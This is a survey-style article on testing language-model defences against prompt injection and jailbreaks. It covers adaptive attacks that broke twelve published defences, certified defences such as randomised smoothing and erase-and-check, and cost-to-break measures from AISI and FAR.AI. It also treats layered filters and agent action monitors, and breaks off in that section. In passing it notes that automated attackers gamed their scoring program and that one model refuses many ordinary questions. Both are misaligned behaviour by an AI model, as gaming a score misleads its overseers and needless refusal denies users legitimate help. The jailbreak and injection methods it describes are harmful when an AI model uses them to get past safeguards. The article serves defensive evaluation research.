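The broadest test of this kind on language models is the one by Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions. They released it in October 2025 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They attacked twelve defences, most of which had reported success rates near zero:

- three that add instructions to the prompt
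- three that train the model on examples of attacks
- four filters
- two that run a hidden test on the material the model reads.

The researchers used four families of attack. Three are automated: a program proposes attacks, scores the results and uses the best ones to propose more. Gradient-based attacks calculate which tokens to change. In reinforcement learning, the attacker is a language model whose parameters change after each round to make high-scoring attacks more likely. In search, a language model rewrites earlier attempts using feedback, but its parameters stay the same. The fourth family is human attacks, which came from a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the researchers picked the attacks they thought most likely to work.

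Attacks by Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences. Circuit Breakers, a training method meant to stop jailbreaks, failed on every request in a standard list. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 trained to resist prompt injections, succeeded 96% of the time, compared with a previously reported 2%. The most resistant filter, PIGuard, let through 71% of attacks. Nasr and colleagues checked the successes by hand, which was important because their automated attackers sometimes learned to fool the scoring program.

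The two defences on which attack success rose from as little as 1% to more than 95% both add instructions to the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to show the model which text it can trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. The success rates depended heavily on the model being defended. The table shows the percentage of prompt injections that succeeded on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, both from 2025. The tests used 80 simulated tasks in which an agent handled things like messages, calendars and travel bookings.

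| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, ready-made attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search attack | GPT-5 Mini, ready-made attack | GPT-5 Mini, search attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |
| MELON (hidden test) | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |

The ready-made attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, but the search attack succeeded 75% of the time. A developer who relied on the ready-made attack would have concluded that the model didn't need a defence.

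The 1% figure seems to come from running Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, where the ready-made attack succeeded only 5% of the time even without Spotlighting. On Gemini, Spotlighting barely helped even against the ready-made attack. Most of the apparent protection therefore came from the model itself.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences of this type do not make a model more robust. That fits the Gemini results, but on GPT-5 Mini Spotlighting cut the success of the search attack from 75% to 47%. Each task got only one run and results varied a lot between runs, so gaps of a few points mean little, but a 28-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Nasr and colleagues believe that a bigger budget would overcome GPT-5 Mini as well, which is plausible but untested. PIGuard also gave some protection on both models, but on Gemini it cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed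 from 74% to 39%.

As a group, human attackers did better than the search program. On the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both attacked, at least one person succeeded on every combination, while the program succeeded on 69%. But this compares many people's attempts with a single run of the program. Only three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

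Several of the same researchers wrote the earlier papers on image defences, so results from other groups are useful. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences against prompt injection and got past all of them, with attack success rates above 50%.

AI agents can now do some of this work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked agents to break published image defences, and the best success rate on real research code was 21%. *Claudini* (2026) reported that agents with full access to the models they attacked had devised, without human help, attack algorithms that beat more than 30 existing ones. These results weaken the claim by Tramèr and colleagues that adaptive attacks can't be automated. *Claudini* proposes such agents as the minimum test for any new defence,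 which would give language models something like AutoAttack.

An adaptive attack can still be weak. *RATION* (2026) describes an access-control system for agents and tests it with a hand-written attack designed with knowledge of the system. This attack succeeded less often than the benchmark's ready-made attacks, possibly because the benchmark's creators had already refined those against another agent. The evaluation also included automated attacks that could run the agent up to 200 times per task. All of these were tuned against RATION and not against the rival defences it was compared with, so the rivals may look stronger than they are, as the paper acknowledges.

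### Is an attacker with unlimited computing power realistic?

Many people who run security systems would object that attackers rarely go to this much trouble. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) use cases from companies, including Facebook's fight against spam, to argue that attackers mostly use simple, cheap methods. They say that anyone with enough resources can defeat any system, so a defence should aim to raise the attacker's costs, and a threat model should include those costs. On this view, an attack that needs a huge computing budget is weak evidence against a defence.

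Nasr and colleagues defend their heavy use of computing power as standard practice in security, going back to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs. Testers assume that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power, so that the result depends on the defence and not on how much computing power the testers had. A defence may still rely on computational difficulty, as encryption does, but breaking it should take more computing power than anyone has.

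A better reply, based on their data, is that the search attack usually needed few queries when it succeeded. It was allowed up to 800 per task, but the median for successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro was 13 with no defence and between 14 and 46 with one, depending on the defence. The highest median on GPT-5 Mini was 110. These figures exclude the tasks where the search failed, but they show that one person with an ordinary account could have carried out most of the successful attacks. The objection is stronger against the reinforcement learning attack, which trained a language model over many sessions.

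The attacker's access to feedback is a more questionable assumption than its computing power. The search attack used the agent's response to each attempt, and against filters it also used the filter's confidence. Someone who plants a prompt injection on a web page usually can't see how strangers' agents react to it. They could practise on their own copy of the system, but only if they can get one.

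The objection is right that the worst-case standard doesn't measure how hard a defence was to break. Suppose one defence raises the number of attempts an attacker needs from 14 to 14,000 and another leaves it at 14. A tester with a large enough budget would report both as broken, although the first could stop nearly every attacker in practice.

The competition gives only a weak indication of the difficulty. In one task on Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. But in a task on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% succeeded without a filter called PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how hard they tried. Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

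### Certificates and randomised smoothing

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a defined set can succeed. It gives the lower limit that a test can't:

certified share ≤ robustness ≤ share that survives the test

Sometimes the proof follows from the defence's design. In one group of defences, the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so a prompt injection can't add a new action to the plan. Nasr and colleagues didn't test these defences because the attacks were bound to fail on most of the chosen tasks. This design doesn't suit the many tasks in which an agent must read something before it can decide what to do.

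*Randomised smoothing* is a widely used method for classifiers, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analyse in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The defender makes many copies of a picture and adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy. The classifier labels each copy, and the defender uses the most common label as the final answer.

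An attacker who makes a small change to the picture shifts all the noisy copies by the same small amount. If the noise is much larger than the shift, the new copies are spread over nearly the same range as the old ones, so the vote can't change much. Let pA be the share of copies that get the winning label and pB the share that get the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that the winner stays the same for every change smaller than

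R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

R is the certified *radius*. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, and R is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

With only two labels, the proof works by finding the classifier that would be worst for the defender, among all those that would produce the observed vote. For that classifier, a change of size s reduces the winner's share to

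Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − s/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve to the left of z. In the example, a change of size 0.3 reduces the winner's share from 90% to 75%, and a change of size 0.64 reduces it to 50%, at which point the winner can change. For any other classifier with the same vote, the winner's share falls by no more than this. Cohen and colleagues also show that nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote alone.

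The theorem makes no assumptions about how the classifier works, so it applies to very large ones. However, the defender can only estimate pA by sampling, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty. Certifying a large radius also takes a lot of computing. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 99.3%, which gives a radius of 1.23 when σ is 0.5. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius increases to only 1.90.

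Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They certified a correct label for 49% of photographs at a radius of 0.5, but for only 12% at a radius of 3. Certifying the larger radius also required more noise, which lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 67% to 44%.

These radii are small. A radius of 1 allows an attacker to change 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255. Changing *every* colour value in a 224 by 224 pixel photograph by 8 steps is a change of size 12, yet people would barely notice it. Attackers can therefore go well outside the certified set and remain inconspicuous. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes a "Shadow Attack" designed to defeat certified defences. Such an attack doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't cover changes that large.

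### Erase-and-check

Words can't be shifted by a small amount of noise, so certificates for text usually rely on deleting or replacing parts of it. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents *erase-and-check*, which protects an input filter from an attacker who appends up to d tokens to a harmful request to confuse the filter.

The procedure runs the filter on the whole prompt, then deletes the last token and runs the filter again, and continues until it has deleted d tokens. It blocks the prompt if any version looks harmful. Suppose that d is 20 and the attacker added 12 tokens. After 12 deletions, what remains is exactly the original request. If the filter catches that request on its own, the procedure will catch the attacked version, whichever 12 tokens the attacker chose. Therefore,

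detection rate on attacked requests ≥ filter's detection rate on plain requests

The defender can calculate the certificate just by measuring the filter on plain requests, without running any attacks. Llama 2, used as a filter, caught 92% of 520 harmful requests. DistilBERT, a smaller model trained for the purpose, caught all 120 requests kept back for testing. These lower limits depend on the list of requests, and a perfect score on 120 is compatible with a true rate of about 97.5% on similar requests.

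The guarantee is stronger than smoothing could give here. If a majority of the versions had to look harmful, the defender could certify against at most d/2 added tokens. Erase-and-check needs only one version to look harmful, because it isn't designed to stop attackers from making harmless prompts look harmful. Kumar and colleagues reason that users have no motive to get their own prompts refused. That is true of jailbreaks, but a third party who wants to disrupt someone else's agent could plant text that triggers the filter.

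The number of checks depends on where the attacker can put the extra tokens. If they all go at the end, 20 tokens require 21 checks. If they form one block anywhere in the prompt, the number of checks is roughly the maximum block length times the prompt length. If they can be scattered, the procedure has to try every combination of deletions. With up to six deletions, this took an average of 28 seconds per prompt, on prompts that averaged about 14 tokens. A prompt of that length has about 6,500 versions to check, and one of 40 tokens has 4.6 million. Checking a random 30% of the versions is much faster and still caught more than 90% of attacks in tests with tokens added at the end, but the proof no longer applies.

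Each extra check is also another chance to block a harmless prompt. With up to 20 deletions at the end, the two filters passed 97% and 98% of harmless prompts, but these were easy ones, on subjects such as solar energy and Halloween. The filters could do much worse on prompts that come close to a forbidden subject. For example, when the procedure deletes the last word of "how to build a bomb shelter", it leaves "how to build a bomb".

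The biggest gap is that the proof covers only tokens added to a request that the filter already catches. It doesn't cover rewording the request, presenting it as fiction, writing it in code or spreading it over several messages, which are among the most common jailbreaks. The 92% is a valid lower limit for attacks that add tokens, but it is no evidence about the others.

### Certified defences in 2025 and 2026

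Some later certificates depend on assumptions about the attack itself. SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and goes with the majority of the model's responses. If each copy independently resists the jailbreak with probability α, the chance that at least half of them resist is

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

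where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and α = 0.8, the chance is 99.4%.

It is hard to know α. The proof set out in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) assumes that a jailbreak always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) argues that this rarely holds, because in experiments the success rate fell gradually, rather than straight to zero, as more characters changed. It replaces the assumption with a weaker one, that the jailbreak fails with probability at least 1 − ε. This is more believable, but ε is estimated from known attacks, and an attacker can look for a new one that survives more changes. The proof for images doesn't have this weakness, because it covers every change below a certain size.

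In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoid the assumption by deleting random parts of the prompt and certifying against changes to a limited number of tokens. They report that the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama 3 fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. That drop is a test result and not part of the certified guarantee, so the defence's true robustness could be much lower than it suggests.

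Cheng and colleagues also had to train the model to handle prompts with missing pieces. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), which applies smoothing to language models that look for attacks in network traffic, shows how much such training can matter. On one dataset with three categories, a Llama 3 model without special training had a certified accuracy of 33%, no better than guessing. After training on noisy data, it reached 82%.

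Other researchers are trying to certify parts of larger systems. *SMSR* (2026) protects the memory that an agent keeps between sessions, provided the attacker controls only a limited number of entries. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) proposes certificates for whole conversations. But *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that handle both images and text, finds that certificates are best suited to individual components, such as the part that processes images. Certifying the whole path from an input to a reply that follows instructions remains difficult, and current guarantees don't cover most attacks on a model's safety rules.

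For now, certificates are most useful where something outside the model limits the attacker. A developer may be able to cap how many entries a stranger can write to an agent's memory, and a proof that assumes such a cap applies to the real system. Nothing similar limits what a chatbot user can type, so claims about resistance to jailbreaks still rest mainly on adaptive tests.

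## Measuring a defence by what it costs to break

A developer might be able to choose between defences by comparing how much effort it took to break each one. Adaptive attacks get past so many defences that knowing one was broken doesn't help with the choice.

### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures effort by how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. By December 2025 they had found one in every system they had tested, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, so all would have failed a yes-or-no test, but the time needed varied greatly. For biological misuse, it was 40 times as long for one model as for another released six months earlier. The British government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. In *State of Jailbreaks*,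 a talk about AISI's work, Davies gives figures of 10 minutes and seven hours for some models.

The same talk suggests that these gains come from work on particular dangers. Jailbreaking a model for biological misuse took about five hours, compared with about 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were hardly any harder to jailbreak, as capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies concludes that developers get stronger defences by investing in them, and can't expect them to come automatically with more capable models.

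How much an hour of expert time achieves depends on the expert, however. Someone who has spent two years breaking similar models may already know tricks that work on the next one, and need only minutes where a capable newcomer would need weeks. Luck also matters. Suppose the chance of finding a jailbreak is the same in every hour of work, and testers search once on each of two equally strong models. There is a 25% chance that the second search takes at least three times as long as the first, but only about a 2% chance that it takes at least 40 times as long. A 40-fold rise is therefore hard to attribute to luck, but a threefold rise would mean little without repeated searches.

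### How FAR.AI searched for jailbreaks

FAR.AI, a California research nonprofit, tried to make effort comparable across models by running the same large set of attacks on each one and calculating what the search cost. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and its results from July 2026.

They started with 67 techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own, for example by presenting it as a gap to fill in a fictional document. The other 44 are additions, such as a persona, an encoding or a follow-up message. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so the researchers sampled 1,000 combinations at random. An experienced red-teamer then built another 500, choosing additions that tend to work but spreading the combinations evenly across the 23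 standalone techniques.

The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. There were 72 requests in each. Half were technical questions whose answers would be dangerous whatever the user's stated purpose, and half stated a harmful aim openly. Running all 1,500 candidates on all 360 requests would have taken 540,000 attempts per model, so the researchers screened the candidates in three rounds, separately for each model and domain:

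| Round | Requests per domain | Share that must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 others | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75% |

A candidate that passed the third round counted as a universal jailbreak for that model in that domain. The first round needs few requests to remove weak candidates, and it rarely rejects a strong one. A jailbreak that works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four out of eight, compared with 6% for one that works on 20%.

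The attacks were fixed in advance, and the tests covered only ordinary chat without tools. The researchers also didn't check whether the answers were correct, so a universal jailbreak in these results is one that gets detailed, relevant answers, some of which might not work.

### Turning a search into a price

The simplest price is the total spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. But an attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost for someone who goes through the candidates in random order and stops at the first success:

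cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate

An attempt is one request with one candidate jailbreak, and it costs what the developer charges to process the text. The number of candidates an attacker tries depends on how common working jailbreaks are. If one in 50 works, the attacker will try about 50 on average.

The attempts per candidate depend on how sure the attacker wants to be that a jailbreak is reliable. The researchers want to tell a jailbreak that works on 75% of requests from one that works on 85%. They accept a 5% chance of wrongly passing the weaker one and a 20% chance of missing the stronger one. The standard formula for the number of trials is

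n = [(1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.10]² ≈ 102.6

which rounds up to 103. The two square roots measure how much individual results vary at each success rate. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the distances on a standard bell curve that leave 5% and 20% in the tail, and 0.10 is the gap between the two rates. With 103 trials, a pass mark of about 82% gives both of the desired error rates. Telling 75% from 80% would take 441 trials, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed.

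The cost model passes a candidate that succeeds 78 times out of 103, or about 75%, instead of using the 82% pass mark. A jailbreak with a true success rate of exactly 75% would pass nearly half the time, and more than a third of the time after the markdown that the model applies to less reliable candidates. A budget of 103 attempts is reasonable for a careful attacker, but the 5% error rate behind that number doesn't apply to the prices.

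A sensible attacker won't run 103 trials on every candidate. In the model, they run eight first and continue only if at least half succeed. If a share s of candidates gets that far, the average is

attempts per candidate = 8 + s × (103 − 8)

Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, one candidate in 50 works, and 10% of candidates pass the first eight trials. Each candidate then takes 17.5 attempts on average, and the search costs about $44, compared with about $258 without screening. Screening makes a similar difference in FAR.AI's results. For Grok 4.5, a model from SpaceXAI, it cut the estimated price of a chemical weapons jailbreak from $719 to $102.

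Finally, the model raises the price when successful candidates resemble each other. It measures the overlap between two candidates as the number of techniques they share, divided by the number that appear in either. If m successful candidates count equally and every pair has overlap ρ, the price is multiplied by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The multiplier is 1 for ten successes with nothing in common, 5.5 if each pair shares half its techniques, and 10 if all ten are practically the same. Timm and colleagues reason that ten versions of one idea are a single weakness, which is harder to find than ten separate ones.

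That is doubtful for the attacker they describe. If ten of 1,000 candidates work, an attacker drawing at random will need about 91 draws on average to find one, whether or not the ten resemble each other. The overlap matters more to the developer, who might block all ten with one fix. The correction therefore makes a model look more expensive to break when its weaknesses may only be easier to fix.

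### What it cost to break four models

The table gives the main results for the four newest models tested. The domain prices are for the attacker who screens candidates and stops at the first success. They exclude domains where no universal jailbreak was found.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
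| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built candidates | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average spent per universal jailbreak, random search | $58 | $278 | none found | none found |
| Estimated price of the first one, by domain | $102–$206 | $307–$581 | none found | none found |

A jailbreak appears in the first two rows if it was universal in at least one domain. The average cost and the cost of the first success can rank domains differently. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives an average of $24 for Grok 4.5 in cyberattacks, its cheapest domain on that measure. But the estimated cost of the first success in cyberattacks is $206, the highest of the four domains where anything worked. The post also says $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain tested. The technical report doesn't support this, since it found no universal jailbreak for Grok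 4.5 in biology.

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The published prices don't include the expert's time or the work of building the toolkit. They apply to someone who already has FAR.AI's tools and lets them run. An expert could therefore pay much less in fees to find a jailbreak, while someone starting from nothing might need far more time. Timm and colleagues accept this and recommend using the prices mainly to compare models.

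Grok looks consistently cheaper to break than Gemini. It was cheaper under every cost-model setting the researchers tried. Depending on how many trials the attacker used for screening, the median cost over the five domains ranged from $122 to $925 for Grok and from $285 to $3,300 for Gemini. Grok was also weaker without any jailbreak. When the researchers sent each of the 180 technical requests ten times as a plain question, Grok answered 15 of them at least once, while each of the other three models answered at most one.

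However, the price partly reflects what the developer charges. If a company doubled its fees and changed nothing else, its model would appear twice as hard to break. The share of random candidates that work doesn't depend on fees, so it is a useful check. By that measure, Gemini is 3.5 times as resistant as Grok, compared with 4.8 times by average price.

A defence can also be expensive to break because it refuses too much. Claude Fable 5's outer filters blocked all the plain harmful requests before the model produced any text, but this is less impressive because the same model also refuses many ordinary questions. The leaderboard doesn't measure what honest users lose to these refusals.

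FAR.AI's prices are for models available in July 2026. For newer models, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a security company, reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, this was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon on requests about chemical weapons. If every attempt had the same chance, attackers would need about 71 and 18 attempts on average, respectively. These counts can't be converted into FAR.AI's prices because they are for a single break, and a jailbreak that works on most requests in a domain would presumably take longer to find.

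### Errors that raise the price

FAR.AI's judge consists of three automated checks, and a reply has to pass all of them. The checks rate whether the model complied, whether the reply is relevant, and how much of the expected harmful content it contains. To test the judge, five FAR.AI red-teamers labelled 600 replies by hand. After they reviewed the disagreements, the judge had a false positive rate of 2.3% and missed 23.6% of the real successes.

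These errors make models look harder to break, and the effect on a 75% bar could be large. If the judge misses 23.6% of successes regardless of the jailbreak, a jailbreak must actually work on about 98% of requests to score 75% on average. In biology the judge missed a third of the successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would score about 67% on average and would usually fail the third round.

This may be one reason why nobody at FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models, but it is probably not the main one. Even Grok and Gemini, which the researchers broke easily in other domains, have filters that blocked more than 80% of the plain biology requests before the model replied. The same judge recognised ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3, an older model, which suggests that the judge misses fewer successes when a jailbreak is strong.

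The judge's miss rate is unknown for the most resistant models. The hand-labelled sample included 200 replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, predecessors of the two models that held out, but none of those replies was a real success that the judge could have missed.

### What "more than $14,200" means

Timm and colleagues could not calculate a price for breaking Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in any of the five domains, because there were no successful attacks to divide the cost by. They list ">$14.2k" instead, and do the same for Grok and Gemini in biology. The figure relies on the *rule of three*, a quick way to interpret a run of failures.

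If a share r of all candidates works, the chance that n random candidates all fail is (1 − r)ⁿ. The largest r that is still reasonably compatible with n failures is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 failures, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such candidates work. An attacker would then have to try at least 333 on average, and multiplying that number by the cost per candidate gives a minimum price. The expert's 500 failures give a looser limit of 0.6%, but they count for more than the formula suggests because candidates of that kind worked 77% of the time on Grok.

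The report overstates the result when it says that, if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker will have to spend at least $14,200 to find it. The rule sets a minimum only for the *average* cost of the search, and some lucky attackers will spend less. If 0.3% of candidates worked, 26% of attackers would find a working one within their first 100 tries.

The dollar figure is also hard to interpret. According to the formula, the minimum should depend on what each company charges and how many trials each candidate gets. Yet it is $14,200 for all four models, and it stays the same for an attacker who skips the screening, although skipping it could raise the number of trials per candidate from 8 to 103. The figure seems to be a single cap applied to every empty cell rather than a separate estimate for each. FAR.AI's headline that prices varied more than a hundredfold depends on this cap. The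 shares of working candidates support a more modest claim, that at least 21 times as many random candidates worked on Grok as on either of the two resistant models, and at least six times as many on Gemini.

All of this applies only to candidates drawn from the same pool in the same way. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, because running such a search for every request would have been too expensive. They note that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most resistant models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The minimum price is therefore based on the kind of attack least likely to work on the two models for which it matters most. The prompt injection tests on GPT-5 Mini showed how misleading results from fixed attacks can be.

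Somebody has found a universal jailbreak for one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, co-written by a researcher on the leaderboard, mentions one that got the model to help with cyberattacks. This doesn't contradict FAR.AI's result, which never ruled out other kinds of attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* warns that its dollar figures measure how hard an attack is to find with FAR.AI's tools and are not market prices, so ">$14.2k" is not the price of breaking GPT-5.6 Sol.

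### Cost with and without the defence

FAR.AI's prices are for whole systems. As with success rates, judging a single defence requires a comparison with the same model without it, in this case by dividing the price with the defence by the price without it. This ratio is also less arbitrary than the prices themselves, because if a company doubles its fees, or the testers are twice as fast as most attackers, both prices change by the same factor and the ratio stays the same.

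Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested a defence against jailbreaks that unfold over several messages. They trained a small Llama model to write down signs of manipulation before each reply, weigh an innocent explanation of the conversation against a hostile one, and then answer fully, answer cautiously or decline. The average success rate of seven existing attack methods was 14.5% with the defence and 74.9% without it. They also report that each successful attack took significantly more effort with the defence in place.

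At those success rates, a successful attack would cost about 5.2 times as much with the defence (74.9/14.5) if every attempt cost the same. The real ratio is probably higher, because an attacker who meets resistance tends to send more messages. But attackers could lower it by designing attacks that avoid the signs of manipulation the model looks for.

A ratio leaves out the starting price. A defence that raises the price of a jailbreak from $5 to $50 has the same ratio as one that raises it from $5,000 to $50,000, but only the second is likely to put off an attacker with a few hundred dollars. Developers should publish both prices along with the ratio.

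### Discounting slow successes

Another approach keeps the attack success rate but gives less credit for attacks that take longer. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, argue that every query to the target is another chance for the developer to notice the attack. They score each request as

score = max(0, S − c × (K/N)²)

Here S is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed, K is the number of queries after the first, N is the most the attack may use, and c sets the size of the penalty. The cost-aware success rate is the average score over all requests.

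Menon and Cheng chose c = 0.2, so every success scores between 0.8 and 1, however long it took. An attack that succeeds on 60% of requests therefore scores at least 48%, and always outscores one that succeeds on 45% of requests at the first try. For a developer who bans users after a few suspicious queries, the quick attack is the greater threat. A larger c would reverse that ranking, but the method doesn't determine how large c should be. Choosing it would take data on how likely the developer's monitors are to catch an attack on each query.

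The choice of N causes a bigger problem. The GCG attack could run for up to 250 steps and the PAIR attack for up to 20, and each was penalised according to the share of its own limit that it used. A PAIR attack that uses all 20 steps therefore loses as much as a GCG attack that uses all 250. On all three models in the study, PAIR's cost-aware rate was exactly 0.8 times its ordinary rate (48% instead of 60% on the Zephyr model, for example), which is the ratio that results when every success is penalised for the full limit. PAIR's cost-aware rates therefore don't show how quickly it succeeded.

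Some steps also give a developer no chance to notice anything. GCG needs full access to the model, so an attacker would normally run it on a downloaded copy, where no company is watching. Its 250 steps use computing power but carry little risk of a ban.

A single discounted number also loses information that a graph could keep. Menon and Cheng mention a related method, from *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which plots risk against the computing power spent on the attack. Such a curve would let developers read off the success rate at whatever budget their threat model specifies, without choosing a value for c. The graph could also use money or expert hours in place of computing power.

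### When attackers share a jailbreak

All of these measures concern the first person to break a defence. Later attackers may be able to copy the result. If a search costs C, m people use the jailbreak before it stops working, and each of them pays u to use it, the average cost per attacker is

C/m + u

A $14,200 search shared by 100 people costs each of them $142. If the finder posts the jailbreak online for free, everyone else pays only u, which may be a few cents.

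The same is true of expert hours, because a jailbreak that took seven hours to find may take a minute to paste. For people who copy a jailbreak, the ratio of defended to undefended cost falls towards 1, since their cost is about one query with or without the defence. The cost-aware success rate rises to the ordinary one, because it does not discount an attack that works on the first query.

However, Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly, because developers block the ones that circulate widely, so they rewrote the published techniques for their own tests. An attacker who does this saves part of the search but still has to adapt the idea. How many people benefit from a shared jailbreak then depends on how quickly the developer blocks copies.

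Some developers don't block them at all. *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI's evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found that a public jailbreak made for the previous model worked unchanged on the new one. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested.

Attackers can also avoid a defence that is expensive to break by choosing a different model. Someone who only needs an answer that several models could give will attack whichever is cheapest to break, and in July 2026 that cost was closer to $58 than to $14,200. Anthropic and OpenAI can make their own models harder to break, but this won't stop such a person while a capable competitor's model remains cheap to break. Stronger defences help more when the attacker needs something that only the best-defended models can do.

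## How much a second layer of defence adds

The usual argument for stacking defences is that their miss rates multiply. If each of two filters lets through 10% of attacks, only 1% should get past both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives this rule for any number of layers and criticises the fact that everyone recommends layers without saying how much protection one adds.

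Multiplying works only if the filters' failures are unrelated. Let p1 and p2 be the shares of attacks that the two filters let through. Let ρ be the correlation between their failures, which is 0 when the failures are unrelated and 1 when both filters miss exactly the same attacks. Then

share that gets past both = p1·p2 + ρ√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2))

The first term is the product of the two filters' miss rates, and the second is the extra share of attacks that gets through because the filters tend to fail together. If each filter misses 10% of attacks, the share that gets past both is 1% plus ρ times 9%. That is 5.5% at a correlation of 0.5. Even at a correlation of 0.1 it is 1.9%, nearly twice the share that would get through if the filters failed independently.

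Correlations are harder to interpret when one filter is much better than the other, because ρ then can't get close to 1. If one filter lets through 2% of attacks and the other 50%, the highest possible correlation is 0.14. At that value, every attack that gets past the better filter also gets past the worse one, so the second layer adds nothing even though the correlation is low.

Two filters' failures can be correlated even if the filters have nothing in common. Suppose 90% of attacks are crude and each filter misses 2% of them, while the other 10% are subtle and each filter misses 82% of them. Each filter then misses 10% of attacks overall. Even if the filters fail independently within each group, 6.8% of all attacks get past both, and almost all of these are subtle.

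*CivicShield* (2026), a seven-layer design for government chatbots, estimates that attacks spread over several messages would succeed about 8% of the time even if the layers' failures were strongly correlated, compared with more than 90% against a single layer. But the estimate relies on an assumed correlation and on failure rates from other studies, so it is weak evidence of how the design would perform.

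### Defences that miss the same attacks

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured the overlap between defences that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out. The test set had 1,119 actions, of which 560 were dangerous enough to block. One defence was a set of 174 rules that look for suspicious patterns in the text of an action. The other four were monitors, each a language model that reads the action and gives a verdict.

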